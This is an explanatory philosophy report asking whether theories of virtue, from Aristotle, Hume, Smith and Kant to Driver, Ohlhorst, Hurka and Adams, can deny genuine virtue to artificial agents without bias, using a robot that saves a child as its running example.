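# Can ethical theories reserve genuine virtue for humans and animals without bias?

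## What genuine virtue means and when excluding someone from it is biased

A virtue is a lasting good trait of character, such as honesty or courage, that shows in what an agent does, wants and notices. Moral philosophers have mostly discussed the virtues of humans, and occasionally those of animals. A newer candidate is the artificial agent, a made system such as a robot or language model that selects its own actions in pursuit of goals. Several ethical theories hold that humans, and perhaps animals, can be truly virtuous, but that machines can only behave as if they were. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) notes that some authors use virtue ethics, the approach to morality that centres on character, to design artificial agents, while others, such as Constantinescu and Crisp, argue that robots cannot literally be virtuous. Zare then asks what internal architecture would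 give a machine a character.

Suppose a child steps off the kerb in front of a car, and a passer-by, a dog or a delivery robot pushes her clear. The push is equally hard and well timed in each case, and the child is equally safe afterwards. Which of the three acted virtuously?

All of them did what a brave and kind person would have done, but acting virtuously also requires doing the right thing from a virtue and for the right reasons. The passer-by can fail to meet this requirement as easily as the robot can. The push alone does not show that he acted virtuously, because he may have tripped and knocked the child aside by accident, or pushed her because he knew that her wealthy father was watching.

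### Aristotle's three conditions

The classic account of what is missing comes from Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics* (1105a, in the page numbering that scholars use across editions). He gets there by way of a puzzle. People become just, he has claimed, by doing just acts. But surely anyone who does just acts is just already, as anyone who writes grammatically already knows grammar? Aristotle replies that this fails even for grammar, since a person can write a correct sentence by luck or because somebody else prompted him. He adds that virtues differ from crafts. A good pot is good whatever its maker had in mind. With virtue the agent's state of mind counts too, and Aristotle sets three conditions on it:

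- Knowledge: the agent knows what she is doing.
- Choice: she chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
- Character: the act expresses a formed and stable character.

Aristotle thinks that knowledge is enough for a craft but counts for little in virtue, which depends almost entirely on choice and character. These come from repeatedly doing just and temperate things. He compares people who only theorise about goodness to a patient who listens closely to the doctor but ignores the prescription.

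The passer-by meets the conditions if he saw the danger, pushed the child for her sake, and would have done the same on another day. On Aristotle's view, the dog fails the condition of choice. Later in the same work, he writes that children and the lower animals share in voluntary action but not in choice. However, he adds that acts done on the spur of the moment are also voluntary without being chosen, and a half-second rescue looks like such an act. A natural and plausible reply is that the passer-by's choice came earlier, in the years during which he became someone who reacts this way. A defender of the robot may then ask why its choice could not also have come earlier, in whatever process gave it its dispositions. There may be a good answer, but it has to be about the robot's dispositions rather than how fast it moved.

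Modern virtue ethicists have kept the core of this account and widened it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), revised in May 2026, describes a virtue as a deeply entrenched disposition to notice, value, feel and desire, as well as choose and act, in certain ways. A shopkeeper who never cheats because he fears getting caught is not yet honest. An honest person treats the fact that something would be a lie as a reason against saying it. She also prefers honest friends and is distressed when people close to her deceive others. Because a virtue has so many sides, the entry calls it reckless to attribute one to someone based on a single act, or even several similar acts, especially without knowing the person's reasons.

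Good intentions are not enough either. A kind child often hurts the person she means to help because she does not yet know what helps. She lacks practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to see what a particular situation requires and to decide well about it. Aristotle calls her kindness natural virtue, an early form of virtue that is incomplete without practical wisdom.

### The virtuous person and the self-controlled person

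Suppose two passers-by each push a child out of danger. Anna runs to help at once, with no thought of doing otherwise. Ben doesn't much care what happens to the child and would rather finish his phone call, but he makes himself help because he knows he should. Ben is what Aristotle calls continent, or self-controlled. Aristotle says that neither the self-controlled person nor the temperate person acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, but only the self-controlled person has bad desires to resist. If this distinction applies to rescue as well as pleasure, Ben did the right thing but fell short of virtue.

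Whether difficulty earns someone extra praise depends on what caused it, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A very poor woman who returns a full purse deserves extra admiration if her circumstances made honesty hard, but not if the difficulty was her own craving for other people's money. Many readers will feel that Ben deserves more praise because he had the harder task, but his difficulty was indifference to a child, so it earns him nothing extra.

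The line is less sharp than the example suggests. Schuster (2020) reports in *Complex Harmony* that critics of the traditional picture think virtuous people can also feel torn when the right act means sacrificing something of real value. If they are right, the absence of inner conflict cannot be the whole mark of virtue. Virtue also comes in degrees, and full virtue is rare. Most people who deserve to be called kind have blind spots, such as a coolness towards strangers with certain accents. If "genuine virtue" meant flawless virtue, almost every human would lack it too, and an argument based on it would not single out machines. The fair comparison is between a machine and a decent person who has some faults.

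### Moral agents and moral patients

Whether the robot is a moral agent is easily confused with whether it is a moral patient. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A moral patient has what philosophers call moral status. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) uses Frances Kamm's definition, on which a being with moral status counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are permissible or impermissible for its own sake. A mouse has some moral status, since it is wrong to hurt one without a strong reason, while a rock has none.

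Some beings are moral patients without being full moral agents. A young child is a moral patient if anyone is, but she is not yet a moral agent in the way an adult is. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues, 2022) traces asymmetries in the status of adults and children to this difference in agency and responsibility. Similarly, kicking a dog would wrong it, but hardly anyone would blame a dog for failing to save a child. Artificial minds might be moral agents without being moral patients. Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise the possibility of a system that reasons as a person does but has no phenomenal consciousness, meaning that it has no experiences. They leave open whether such a system is possible and whether it would have any moral status.

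Virtue depends on agency. Even a good argument that a robot can suffer would show how people ought to treat it, but not whether it can be brave. It is doubtful that any machine today is a moral agent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that nothing may currently fit the stronger notions of an artificial moral agent, while the weaker ones risk counting as "ethics" something that involves no reflection or even no action.

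### When leaving machines out is a bias

A theory of virtue can exclude machines without being biased. Any good theory excludes rocks and thermostats, and it may turn out to exclude every machine built so far. Whether the exclusion is biased depends on the excluding condition, which is the requirement that machines supposedly fail, and on how people use it. An exclusion can be biased in three ways.

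Excluding someone from genuine virtue can be biased because the condition used is irrelevant to virtue, as when a critic says that a robot cannot be brave because its frame is aluminium. It can also be biased because the condition is applied unevenly, so that humans or animals who fail it still count as virtuous. For instance, a critic might dismiss a machine's honesty because other people instilled it, but praise a woman for the honesty that her parents instilled in her. Or the critic might demand proof unevenly, accepting ten years of fair dealing as evidence that his neighbour is honest but giving the same record no weight in a machine, without being able to give a reason for the difference.

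An exclusion that looks biased may have a good reason behind it, and the main difficulty in judging one is telling whether it does. A machine's material might matter if some materials cannot support a capacity that virtue needs. Exceptions for human beings may have a rationale too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who lack some of the higher mental capacities that many philosophers take to ground full moral status. Some philosophers therefore deny them full status. Others add another way to qualify, such as belonging to a kind whose members normally have those capacities. Such an addition needs its own defence, because without one it is simply an exemption for one's own group.

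Different standards of evidence can also be reasonable. People readily take normal human behaviour as a sign of consciousness, but as Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, other people also have brains much like one's own. An artificial mind could behave like a person but be built quite differently, so its behaviour would be weaker evidence of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) defend a similar asymmetry in *Against Organic/Artificial Parity in Consciousness Attributions*. If an organic being and an artificial one both have whatever consciousness rests on, both are conscious. But they argue that, all else being equal, an organic being is more likely to be conscious than an artificial one, even if the organic being comes from another planet. An asymmetry supported by an argument is not a prejudice, though the argument may be wrong.

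A biased verdict can still be true. A critic may be right that no existing robot is brave but believe it for a silly reason. Exposing the bias removes that reason for the verdict, but there may be others.

### The principles behind these tests

The demand for a relevant difference has its best-known statement in Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. Their "no-relevant-difference argument" runs as follows:

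1. If one entity deserves some degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them that grounds this.
2. There are possible artificial intelligences that differ from human beings in no such respect.
3. So there are possible artificial intelligences that deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

They think denying the opening premise would make ethics implausibly arbitrary. The four objections they discuss all target the claim about possible machines. These objections are that such machines would always differ from humans psychologically, that people could copy them at will, that they stand outside the human community, and that they owe their existence to their makers. The conclusion is deliberately weak, since it concerns possible machines and implies nothing about any that exist.

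Schwitzgebel and Garza draw what they call the Difference Test from this argument. Anyone who grants one kind of being more consideration than another should be able to identify the difference that justifies it, and those who cannot are open to suspicion of chauvinism or bias. The test does not require a finished theory of what grounds moral status. Schwitzgebel (2023) later wrote that, whatever grounds it, it is not skin colour or the possession of a Y chromosome. Schwitzgebel and Garza do propose, however, that only psychological and social properties count directly, and that a being's body or internal architecture counts only through its effects on these.

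Bostrom (2001) reached a similar view earlier in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, where he compared "carbon-chauvinism" to racism. His 2014 chapter with Yudkowsky (Cambridge University Press) contains two principles. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in the material that implements them. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

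Both principles apply only to beings with the same functions and conscious experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state that the substrate principle does not imply that a digital computer could be conscious, so a philosopher who argues that silicon cannot support feeling does not violate it. A philosopher would violate it by granting that a machine has every feeling and function of a human being but ranking it lower because it is made of silicon. The principle about origin has the same condition. If a procedure during pregnancy caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's moral status would differ from that of other children, but only because the child has no mind. A child who lacked a brain through natural causes would have the same status as that child.

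### What virtue adds

The authors of these principles wrote about moral status, that is, about moral patients. The principles do not carry over to virtue without additions.

Applied to virtue, the opening premise becomes that if one agent can be virtuous and another cannot, they must differ in some way that is relevant to virtue. The capacity for pain may decide whether a being is a moral patient, but it is an open question whether courage or fairness depends on it. Answering it requires an account of what virtue is and an account of why virtue is worth having, including any intrinsic value it has, apart from what it leads to. Without the second account, a theorist could pass the test by defining virtue as an excellence of human beings, which would make humanity relevant by definition. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a similar move, in which an Aristotelian assigns machines a different *telos*,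 or defining purpose. They doubt that this difference would matter to moral status unless a relevant psychological or social difference came with it. The Aristotelian has a stronger case when the question is virtue, since on many such theories a trait is a virtue because it helps its possessor to live well.

Origin needs the most care. Aristotle held that choice and a firm character result from repeated practice. Suppose one agent developed its courage over twenty years and another was manufactured with it, but the two now function and feel exactly the same. Under the ontogeny principle, they have equal moral status. That doesn't settle whether they are equally virtuous, because a history of practice might be part of what virtue is or only the usual way to acquire it.

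Schwitzgebel and Garza compare machines with ordinary human beings because hardly anyone doubts that ordinary human beings have rights. Virtue needs a different standard of comparison, since plenty of people with full moral status have very little of it. The claim to examine is that no machine could be virtuous, and one callous robot doesn't prove this, just as one callous man doesn't prove that no human could be virtuous.

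With these additions, the tests can be applied to any theory that reserves virtue for humans and animals. The tests come from the literature, but the order below is new to this report. The order starts with the theory's own requirements because nobody can judge whether a condition is relevant or evenly applied before knowing what it is for.

1. What does the theory require for virtue, and why is virtue of that kind worth having?
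2. Does the condition that shuts machines out matter to virtue so understood?
3. Do humans and animals have to meet the same condition?
4. Do machines have to supply more proof that they meet it, and if so, is there a good reason?

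## What theories of virtue require and why they value it

The delivery robot that pushed the child clear of the car can be virtuous on one theory and fall short on another. Suppose it has made hundreds of such rescues without ever hesitating. Philosophers who think virtues are traits with good results would take this record as strong evidence of virtue. But if virtue is strength against temptation, as others think, the record means little until we know whether the robot was ever tempted to drive on.

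Philosophers also disagree about why virtue is worth having. Some value it for its results, while others think it has intrinsic value. This affects which conditions can be relevant when deciding whether to exclude an agent from virtue. For example, a critic might say that an agent must have experiences to be brave. If courage matters only for its results, the critic needs to show that experiences improve those results. If courage is good in itself, the critic can argue instead that experience is part of what makes it good.

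### Hume and the chest of drawers

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume defines a virtue as a quality of mind that gives an observer a pleasing feeling of approval. These qualities are useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others. Hume examines the useful ones in *Why Utility pleases*, the fifth section of his second *Enquiry* (1751).

Hume argues that our approval of virtue must rest on some concern for other people's happiness. Self-interest can't fully explain it, since people praise generous deeds from distant ages and countries, and admire a brave enemy whose courage harms them. Hume finds traces of this concern even in selfish people. He thinks no one would step on the gouty toes of a man he had no quarrel with as willingly as he would step on the pavement.

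A character's merit depends on what it tends to produce rather than on what actually results. A good peach tree is still good in a year when snails eat its peaches. Likewise, a robot that lunged for the child but slipped on ice would keep whatever merit its dispositions had.

So far the robot does well, since it reliably helps people and most observers would be pleased to have it on their street. But they would be pleased to have good traffic lights there for the same reason. Hume begins the section with useful objects, such as a ship whose bulging prow looks beautiful to anyone who knows about sailing. If we call a person virtuous for being useful, why don't we call the ship virtuous too?

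Hume answers in a note that an inanimate object can be as useful as a man, but that its usefulness excites different feelings. Approval of a useful man is mixed with affection and esteem, unlike approval of a useful object. Hume holds that nature has made "thinking rational beings" the only proper objects of many human feelings, and that the same qualities in an "insensible, inanimate being" will not excite them. He attributes talk of the virtues of herbs and minerals to a quirk of language.

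In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Hume's friend Adam Smith agrees with Hume that every quality people approve of as virtuous is useful or agreeable to someone. He even says that a prudent and fair character has all the beauty of "the most perfect machine". But he denies that usefulness is the main source of the approval. It seems impossible to him that people should praise a man for no other reason than they would commend a chest of drawers.

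Smith's objection describes Hume's view a little unfairly. Nineteen years earlier, in *Some farther reflections concerning the natural virtues*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume had written that a convenient house and a virtuous character do not cause the same feeling of approval. He held that both feelings come from sympathy and an idea of usefulness, but differ because their objects differ. He could not explain this variation. He found "something very inexplicable" in it and added only that the same is true of all human passions. A better version of Smith's objection still holds, because Hume can report that people feel differently about a man and a cupboard but gives them no reason to.

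Without such a reason, the note is a weak basis for excluding anything. Hume adds a comparison: the same beauty excites no amorous passion when transferred to a different sex, unless nature is "extremely perverted". He mistook a common pattern of feeling for a rule about which feelings are proper, and many people's ordinary attractions break that rule. Someone who felt no esteem for honesty in foreigners could defend that lack of esteem in much the same way.

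Hume offers a better answer in the same section. A statesman who serves one's own country stirs warmer feelings than an equally good one in a remote nation, but people still judge their merits equal. They correct for distance, just as they don't think a man has shrunk because he has walked to the far end of a field. Hume thinks moral language would be impossible without such corrections, since everyone judges from a different position. An observer who feels cool towards the robot should therefore correct for any coolness that comes from its strangeness to him, but he can keep any that comes from the lack of thought or care behind the push, because that is a difference in the robot itself.

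On this reading, Hume's exclusion of furniture is principled, because his theory is about approval of qualities of mind and a chest of drawers has no mind. But the theory doesn't exclude every machine. A machine that reasoned without feeling anything would be "thinking" and perhaps "rational", like people, but also "insensible", like minerals. Hume's note contrasts people with minerals, so he did not have to decide which of these words mattered more.

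### Smith's alternative

Smith explains why approving of a person differs from approving of a useful object, such as a chest of drawers. When people judge someone's conduct, they compare the feelings behind it with those they would have as spectators. If the two agree, they see the conduct as fitting, and Smith calls this fittingness propriety. They can't judge a chest of drawers this way because it has no feelings to compare with theirs.

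He tests this on traits that Hume's theory would explain by their usefulness. He says people admired brilliant work in mathematics before anyone needed to argue that it was useful. Self-command is useful to the person who has it, but the spectator has another reason to admire it. The spectator doesn't feel the pull of a pleasure that somebody else could have today, so a greater pleasure next week looks better to him. A person who waits for it acts as if she felt the same way. Because few people manage this, the spectator approves with some wonder.

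If Smith is right, a virtuous machine would need feelings or desires that a spectator could enter into. This condition for excluding machines is more principled than Hume's, because it follows from an account of what moral approval is. The account is weak in one place, since Smith's first objection to Hume is that it "seems impossible" that we praise people for the same reason we praise furniture. But for readers who share that intuition, his account at least explains it.

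The condition also requires less tender feeling than it seems to. Smith distinguishes humanity, which is feeling keenly for others, from generosity, which is giving up something important of one's own. His example is a soldier who gives up his life to save his officer. The soldier might have been only slightly sad if the officer had died through no fault of the soldier's. His own life matters far more to him, but he sees that it matters very little to everyone else compared with the officer's, and he acts on their view. A machine without tender feelings would therefore lack humanity in Smith's sense, but it might still be capable of generosity if it had something to lose and could see its loss as others would.

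Smith also imagines a man who grows up with no contact with society. This man could view his own good temper with the satisfaction he might take in a well-made machine. But he would feel neither pride in deserving a reward nor shame at deserving blame, because both require the thought of someone else judging him. Here the comparison to a machine counts against a human, even though he has all the feelings that a critic might find missing in a robot.

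### Kant and the being without temptations

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), Immanuel Kant defines virtue as the strength of a person's maxims in doing their duty, where a maxim is the principle that someone acts on. This definition doesn't depend on usefulness or the feelings of spectators. Strength shows only against obstacles, and the obstacles to duty are a person's own inclinations, so virtue is a kind of fortitude in resisting them.

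This changes the verdict on Ben, who wanted to finish his phone call but made himself save the child. Aristotle would count Ben's reluctance against him and call him merely self-controlled. Kant describes a man who has firmly resolved on some enjoyment but gives it up at once, though very reluctantly, when he finds that it would make him neglect a sick father. Kant says this man proves his freedom in the highest degree. Ben does something similar, and Kant would not count his reluctance against him. Kant would still want Ben to change, because he thinks everyone has a duty to make other people's happiness one of their own ends.

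Kant's definition is about human beings, but it isn't obvious that only they could have this kind of strength. Anne Margaret Baxley describes Kantian virtue as the rational self-command by which finite rational beings resist strong natural inclinations. This description might include a rational machine, but it doesn't include every finite rational being. Kant says there is no doctrine of virtue for finite holy beings, whom nothing can tempt to break the moral law. They have morality but don't need virtue, because they have no unruly inclinations to master.

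For Kant, a virtuous agent needs reason that recognises duty, freedom to constrain itself, and inclinations that could lead it astray. Machines might fail to meet these conditions in different ways. A thermostat has neither temptations nor any idea of duty. A machine that fully understood its duty and had no contrary desires would be closer to Kant's holy beings. Kant would deny that it was virtuous, but he ranks holiness above virtue, which is the highest stage that *human* morality can reach. Anyone who cites Kant to show that machines fall short of virtue therefore has to rule out the possibility that some of them would surpass it.

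It is harder to say whether a machine could have inclinations. Suppose the robot's designers gave it a strong drive to deliver parcels on time, and stopping for the child makes it late. The drive competes with the rescue, much as Ben's phone call does. But Kant writes of natural inclinations and of beings whom pleasure can seduce, which suggests that he meant felt desires. A critic who insists on felt desires needs to explain what the feeling adds, since a drive without feeling could still be an obstacle to doing one's duty.

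Kant argues that one person can force another to do something, but cannot force him to make it his own end. *Kant's Conception of Moral Strength* offers an account of virtue based on self-control that is meant to preserve the idea that people must always adopt the maxims of virtue freely. Parents and teachers give children goals, and Kant's argument implies only that the child must make them her own. So a robot doesn't necessarily fail this requirement just because its makers chose all its goals. Whether it could meet the requirement depends on what "making an end one's own" involves.

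Kant is strict with humans too. He refuses to define virtue as a habit of good action acquired through long practice. Unless a person's habit comes from firm principles, he writes, it is like any other "mechanical arrangement", unready for some circumstances and easily upset by new temptations. He also thinks that nobody can be certain that his motives were pure in even a single action, and that many people who have led blameless lives were just lucky to escape temptation. On Kant's view, a critic who rejects the robot's long record because nothing ever tested it should also reject a sheltered person's record.

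Kant values this strength for itself and thinks its worth far exceeds that of any benefits it brings. He distinguishes lacking virtue from having a vice by representing virtue as +*a*, moral weakness as 0, and vice as −*a*. A thermostat would have no place on this scale, because on Kant's view moral weakness belongs only to beings who could have been strong.

### Driver and Ohlhorst on traits that work

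The American philosopher Julia Driver, by contrast, argues in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001) that a moral virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. A single good or bad result therefore doesn't determine whether a trait is a virtue. A generous woman may lend money to a man who spends it on a weapon, but her generosity is still a virtue if generosity usually does good.

Driver denies that virtue always requires knowledge or a good state of mind. Her best-known example is modesty, which she thinks depends on a mistake, because a modest person underrates herself. If she is right, Aristotle's knowledge condition can't apply to every virtue. Her critics reply that a modest person may know exactly how good she is but not care much about it. This seems true of many modest people, so the example is weaker than Driver needs. Her general theory doesn't depend on the example,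 since it rests on the claim that traits are good because of their results.

On this theory, there is no obvious bar to a virtuous machine. The robot has a stable disposition that saves lives. A critic could say that this is only a behavioural trait, not a character trait, but would then have to explain why the difference matters if only results count. Smith's chest of drawers raises the opposite worry, that the theory counts too many things as virtuous, since seat belts systematically save lives too. Driver can answer that a seat belt has no character, but she would also have to explain why character matters. One possible answer is that people use the language of virtue to encourage good dispositions in agents who can respond to encouragement, which a seat belt cannot do. If this is the reason for the restriction, though, any machine whose dispositions improve with praise and correction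 also qualifies.

In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst defines virtue more broadly still, as an excellent disposition of an agent. On this definition, anyone who tries to design an excellent artificial agent is trying to design a virtuous one. Ohlhorst treats each theory of virtue as describing a possible kind of virtue, rather than choosing between them, and asks which kinds an AI system could have. Some of these virtues are moral, but others concern knowledge, beauty or practical purposes.

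Ohlhorst's most useful distinction is between "reliabilist" and "responsibilist" virtues. A reliabilist virtue is a disposition that reliably produces some good, as an archer's skill produces hits. A responsibilist virtue is governed by good motivation and is much closer to what Aristotle had in mind. Ohlhorst counts Driver's theory as reliabilist because it is based only on outcomes.

Reliability is more than a record of success. Ohlhorst borrows a three-part test from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. An attempt is accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it comes from a competence, and apt if it succeeds *because* of that competence. If the robot lunges skilfully for the child, but a gust of wind blows her out of the road just before the robot reaches her, its attempt is not apt because its competence didn't save her. The test addresses part of Aristotle's worry about people who do the right thing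 by luck, and it doesn't refer to motives.

Ohlhorst thinks some AI systems had reliabilist virtues by about 2023. ChatGPT was good at producing plausible text, though not at telling the truth, and the image generator Midjourney was good at producing attractive pictures. He compares these to the virtues of a knife rather than a knight, because the systems had narrow purposes and could not develop the virtues by themselves. They were also poor at recognising their own limits. For example, he says IBM's Watson, a system for diagnosing cancer, might give an arbitrary answer if given black and white photographs of the Teletubbies. These judgements apply to the systems he examined and may not hold for later ones.

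Full responsibilist virtue requires an agent to weigh reasons before it decides. Ohlhorst describes a cautious approach, which credits machines only with reliabilist virtues until some of them are clearly agents, and a more liberal one, which treats agency as a matter of degree and allows that even simple systems have a little. He suggests a compromise in which "auxiliary" dispositions help the reliable ones to work. Curiosity doesn't itself produce true beliefs, for example, but someone may climb a mountain out of curiosity and see more from the top. A language model that habitually checks its answers against an encyclopedia has a similar auxiliary disposition.

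This broad definition makes machine virtue easy to achieve, but a critic of machine virtue can accept it without conceding much. Someone who denies that a robot can be honest can still agree that it is accurate. He means that it lacks an honest person's concern for truth. To refute him, a defender would need to show either that the robot has this concern or that honesty doesn't require it.

### Hurka and Adams on loving the good

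Concern is at the centre of two other theories. Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher, sets out his in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001). He starts with things that are good in themselves apart from virtue, such as pleasure, knowledge and achievement, and with evils such as pain. Virtue is a good attitude towards these goods and evils. "Loving" a thing, for Hurka, can mean wanting it, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it, and "hating" a thing covers the opposite attitudes. Four clauses then give the value of each attitude:

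- If something is intrinsically good, loving it for itself is also intrinsically good.
- If something is intrinsically good, hating it for itself is intrinsically evil.
- If something is intrinsically evil, loving it for itself is also intrinsically evil.
- If something is intrinsically evil, hating it for itself is intrinsically good.

The clauses are recursive, meaning they apply to their own results. Suppose Maya enjoys a swim, and her pleasure is worth 10. Her brother Leo wants her to have this pleasure for its own sake, so his attitude is also good. Hurka holds that an attitude is always worth less than its object, so Leo's must be worth less than 10. If it is worth 4, the total is 14. Their grandmother loves Leo's kindness for itself, so her attitude must be worth less than 4. If it is worth 1.6, the total is 15.6.

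The numbers are only illustrative, but the recursion need not make the total value grow without limit. If every attitude were worth 40% as much as its object, an endless chain of admirers would bring the total to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7.

The rule that attitudes are worth less than their objects matters most when the object is bad. Suppose Maya is in pain, and the pain is worth −10. Leo's compassion adds 4, for a total of −6. This is better than pain that nobody else minds but worse than no pain, so giving Leo a chance to be compassionate is no reason to hurt Maya. If a rival enjoys her pain, the malice in his enjoyment subtracts 4 instead.

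These values can't simply add up. If they did, three compassionate relatives would contribute 12, and Maya's pain would have made the world better by 2. The theory therefore needs some further limit on the total. Machines would make the problem more obvious, since a company could make a million copies of a compassionate robot. But the problem already arises with three human relatives, so it gives no reason to treat machines differently.

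Hurka's clauses apply only to loving a thing *for itself*. If Leo wants Maya to be happy just so that she will lend him her car, his attitude has no value under these clauses. The same applies to a robot that protects children only to get a higher score. But Hurka does not require a long history or a settled character. On his view, a good attitude held for only one afternoon can be virtuous, even if it is out of character. This departs from Aristotle and from the usual idea of a virtue as a lasting trait. It also makes it harder to exclude a machine for being too new.

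Robert Merrihew Adams, an American philosopher, restores the requirement that virtue be a lasting trait. In *A Theory of Virtue* (2006), he defines virtue as persisting excellence in being for the good. People can be "for" a good by loving it, respecting it, wanting it, working for it or standing up for it symbolically. A political prisoner who can't help anyone may still be for justice every day of her sentence. If her devotion had no effects at all, it would be hard to find any value in it on a theory like Driver's, but Adams can still call it an excellent way to be.

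Adams also thinks that human virtue is real but frail and patchy, and that it often depends on favourable circumstances and the support of others. A critic who accepts this can't rule out virtue in a machine just because its good conduct depends on its setting.

Hurka's and Adams's theories require a virtuous agent to have attitudes, but not a particular origin or a living body. Foot and Hursthouse, by contrast, connect virtue with what it is for a living thing to do well. For Hurka and Adams, the robot qualifies only if it can literally want the child to be safe or, in Adams's terms, be for her safety.

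### Can an attitude that nobody experiences be good in itself?

Suppose the robot does want the child to be safe, in whatever sense something without phenomenal consciousness can want anything. It ranks her safety above its other goals, makes plans to protect her, and would do so even if it gained nothing, but it feels nothing. Hurka counts wanting, pursuing and taking pleasure in something as forms of loving it. Taking pleasure seems to require experience, but wanting and pursuing perhaps do not. If the child's safety is worth 10, does the robot's pursuit of it add 4 to the value of the world, or 0?

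There is a strong tradition in favour of 0. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that nothing seems ultimately good when it has no relation to any consciousness. One can support this by imagining a planet inhabited only by unfeeling machines that pull each other out of rockfalls for ever. Many people would see no loss if the machines stopped. The machines seem to have a very complicated version of a thermostat's "preference" for 20 degrees, and it is hard to see why complexity should make it valuable.

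The planet is a poor test, however, because nobody lives there whose safety matters. On Hurka's clauses, loving something is good only if the thing loved is good, and the machines may have nothing good to love. A better test keeps the conscious child and compares two unfeeling robots that save her equally well, one that pursues her safety as an end in itself and one that pursues it to collect points. It is much less obvious here whether the world is better for containing the first robot rather than the second.

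Those who think that unfelt attitudes can have value may start with people. A mother in a dreamless sleep still loves her son, and it would be strange to say that her love is worthless until she wakes. Similarly, a doctor knows thousands of useful facts even when she is thinking about something else, and if knowledge is good in itself, it doesn't seem to stop being good at those times. G. E. Moore went further in *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. But he later changed his mind and wrote in *Ethics* (1912) that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains some feeling.

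The sleeping mother doesn't settle the matter, because she has felt her love many times and will feel it again, and its value may depend on that. A harder case is a nurse who for years has arranged the rota to spare a tired colleague, without ever noticing this or feeling anything about it. If her hidden consideration has intrinsic value, an attitude can be good in itself even if nobody has ever experienced it. A critic of machine virtue can reply that the nurse is conscious and the robot is not. But this new condition requires only that the owner of the attitude have some experiences, not that she experience the attitude itself. The critic then has to explain why experiences of other things, such as the taste of coffee, should make the nurse's consideration valuable.

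He can avoid this by saying that the nurse's consideration is merely useful. That is consistent, but it applies to people as well as robots. It would deny intrinsic value to all habits of kindness that people have never felt or noticed in themselves, and some of the most considerate people have many of these.

Neither side has a decisive argument, and the consequences differ from theory to theory. Hurka defines a virtue as an intrinsically good attitude, so an attitude without intrinsic value is not a virtue. For Driver, the robot's trait could have no intrinsic value and still be a virtue because of the lives it saves. Arguments that moral agency requires consciousness are separate, since they would apply even if virtue had no intrinsic value.

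### The theories side by side

For each theory, the last column lists what a machine might lack. An entry doesn't mean that every machine must lack it.

| Theory | What virtue requires | Why virtue is valuable | Excluding condition, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Knowledge, choosing the act for its own sake, and a stable character | It is part of living well | Choice, and a character formed by practice |
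| Hume | A quality of mind that pleases observers as useful or agreeable | It benefits or pleases people, and observers care about this | Being a "thinking rational" being, and perhaps one that feels |
| Smith | Feelings and conduct that a spectator can share and find fitting | It is admirable as fitting, and its usefulness adds to this | Feelings or desires that a spectator can enter into |
| Kant | Strength in doing one's duty against contrary inclinations | It has a worth of its own, far above its usefulness | Reason, freedom, and inclinations to overcome |
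| Driver | A character trait that systematically produces good consequences | It leads to good results | None, unless "character" requires more than stable dispositions |
| Ohlhorst | An excellent disposition of an agent | It depends on the kind of virtue, from usefulness to good motivation | None for reliabilist virtues; weighing reasons for full responsibilist ones |
| Hurka | Loving what is good, or hating what is evil, for itself | It is intrinsically good, though less so than its object | Attitudes, and experience too if unfelt attitudes have no intrinsic value |
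| Adams | Persisting excellence in being for the good | It is excellent and worth having for its own sake | The capacity to be for something, in a lasting way |

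## Must a virtuous being be alive?

Many people who doubt that a robot could be brave would say this is because it isn't alive. The theories in the table do not list life as a requirement, but Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse, two modern philosophers who draw on Aristotle, come close to requiring it. They think a virtue is part of what makes a living thing good as a member of its kind. If they are right, the delivery robot that pushed the child clear of the car could not be virtuous, even with better software.

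### From pruning-knives to people

The Greek word *aretē*, translated as "virtue" or "excellence", once applied to almost anything with a function. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a dagger could cut a vine shoot, but a pruning-knife made for the purpose does it best. A thing's function is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else, and its virtue is whatever makes it do this well. Aristotle applies the same idea to an eye, whose virtue makes it see well, and to a horse, whose virtue makes it good at running, carrying its rider and facing the enemy.

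An essay on machine ethics from AI4Europe, a European AI platform, returns to this older usage and finds no principled difference between the virtues of humans and those of things. In this sense, a paring knife has the virtues of being sharp and flexible, and the delivery robot has virtues such as good brakes. But people who deny that robots can be virtuous don't mean to deny that robots can have virtues of this kind.

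Plato and Aristotle both then narrow the argument. Plato's Socrates says that the soul's work is to rule, deliberate and live, and that justice is the virtue that enables it to do this well. Aristotle asks whether human beings have a function, as flute-players and eyes do. He rules out merely living, which plants also do, and perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. That leaves the active use of reason, so a good human being is one who uses reason well. Crane and Sandler (2017), in *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness*, point out that Aristotle uses no artefacts as examples in this argument, though commentators often add a knife.

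Aristotle's argument supports a critic of machines less than it seems to. He reaches a conclusion about human virtue because he asked about human beings, and he thinks a horse can have its own virtue. His method of elimination also creates a problem for the critic. He sets aside growth and perception because other beings share them. If a machine could reason, he would have to set aside reason too and look for the human function in whatever was left, such as a sense of humour. It is more sensible to say that reason matters in a human life whether or not anything else has it, but then it could also matter in a machine.

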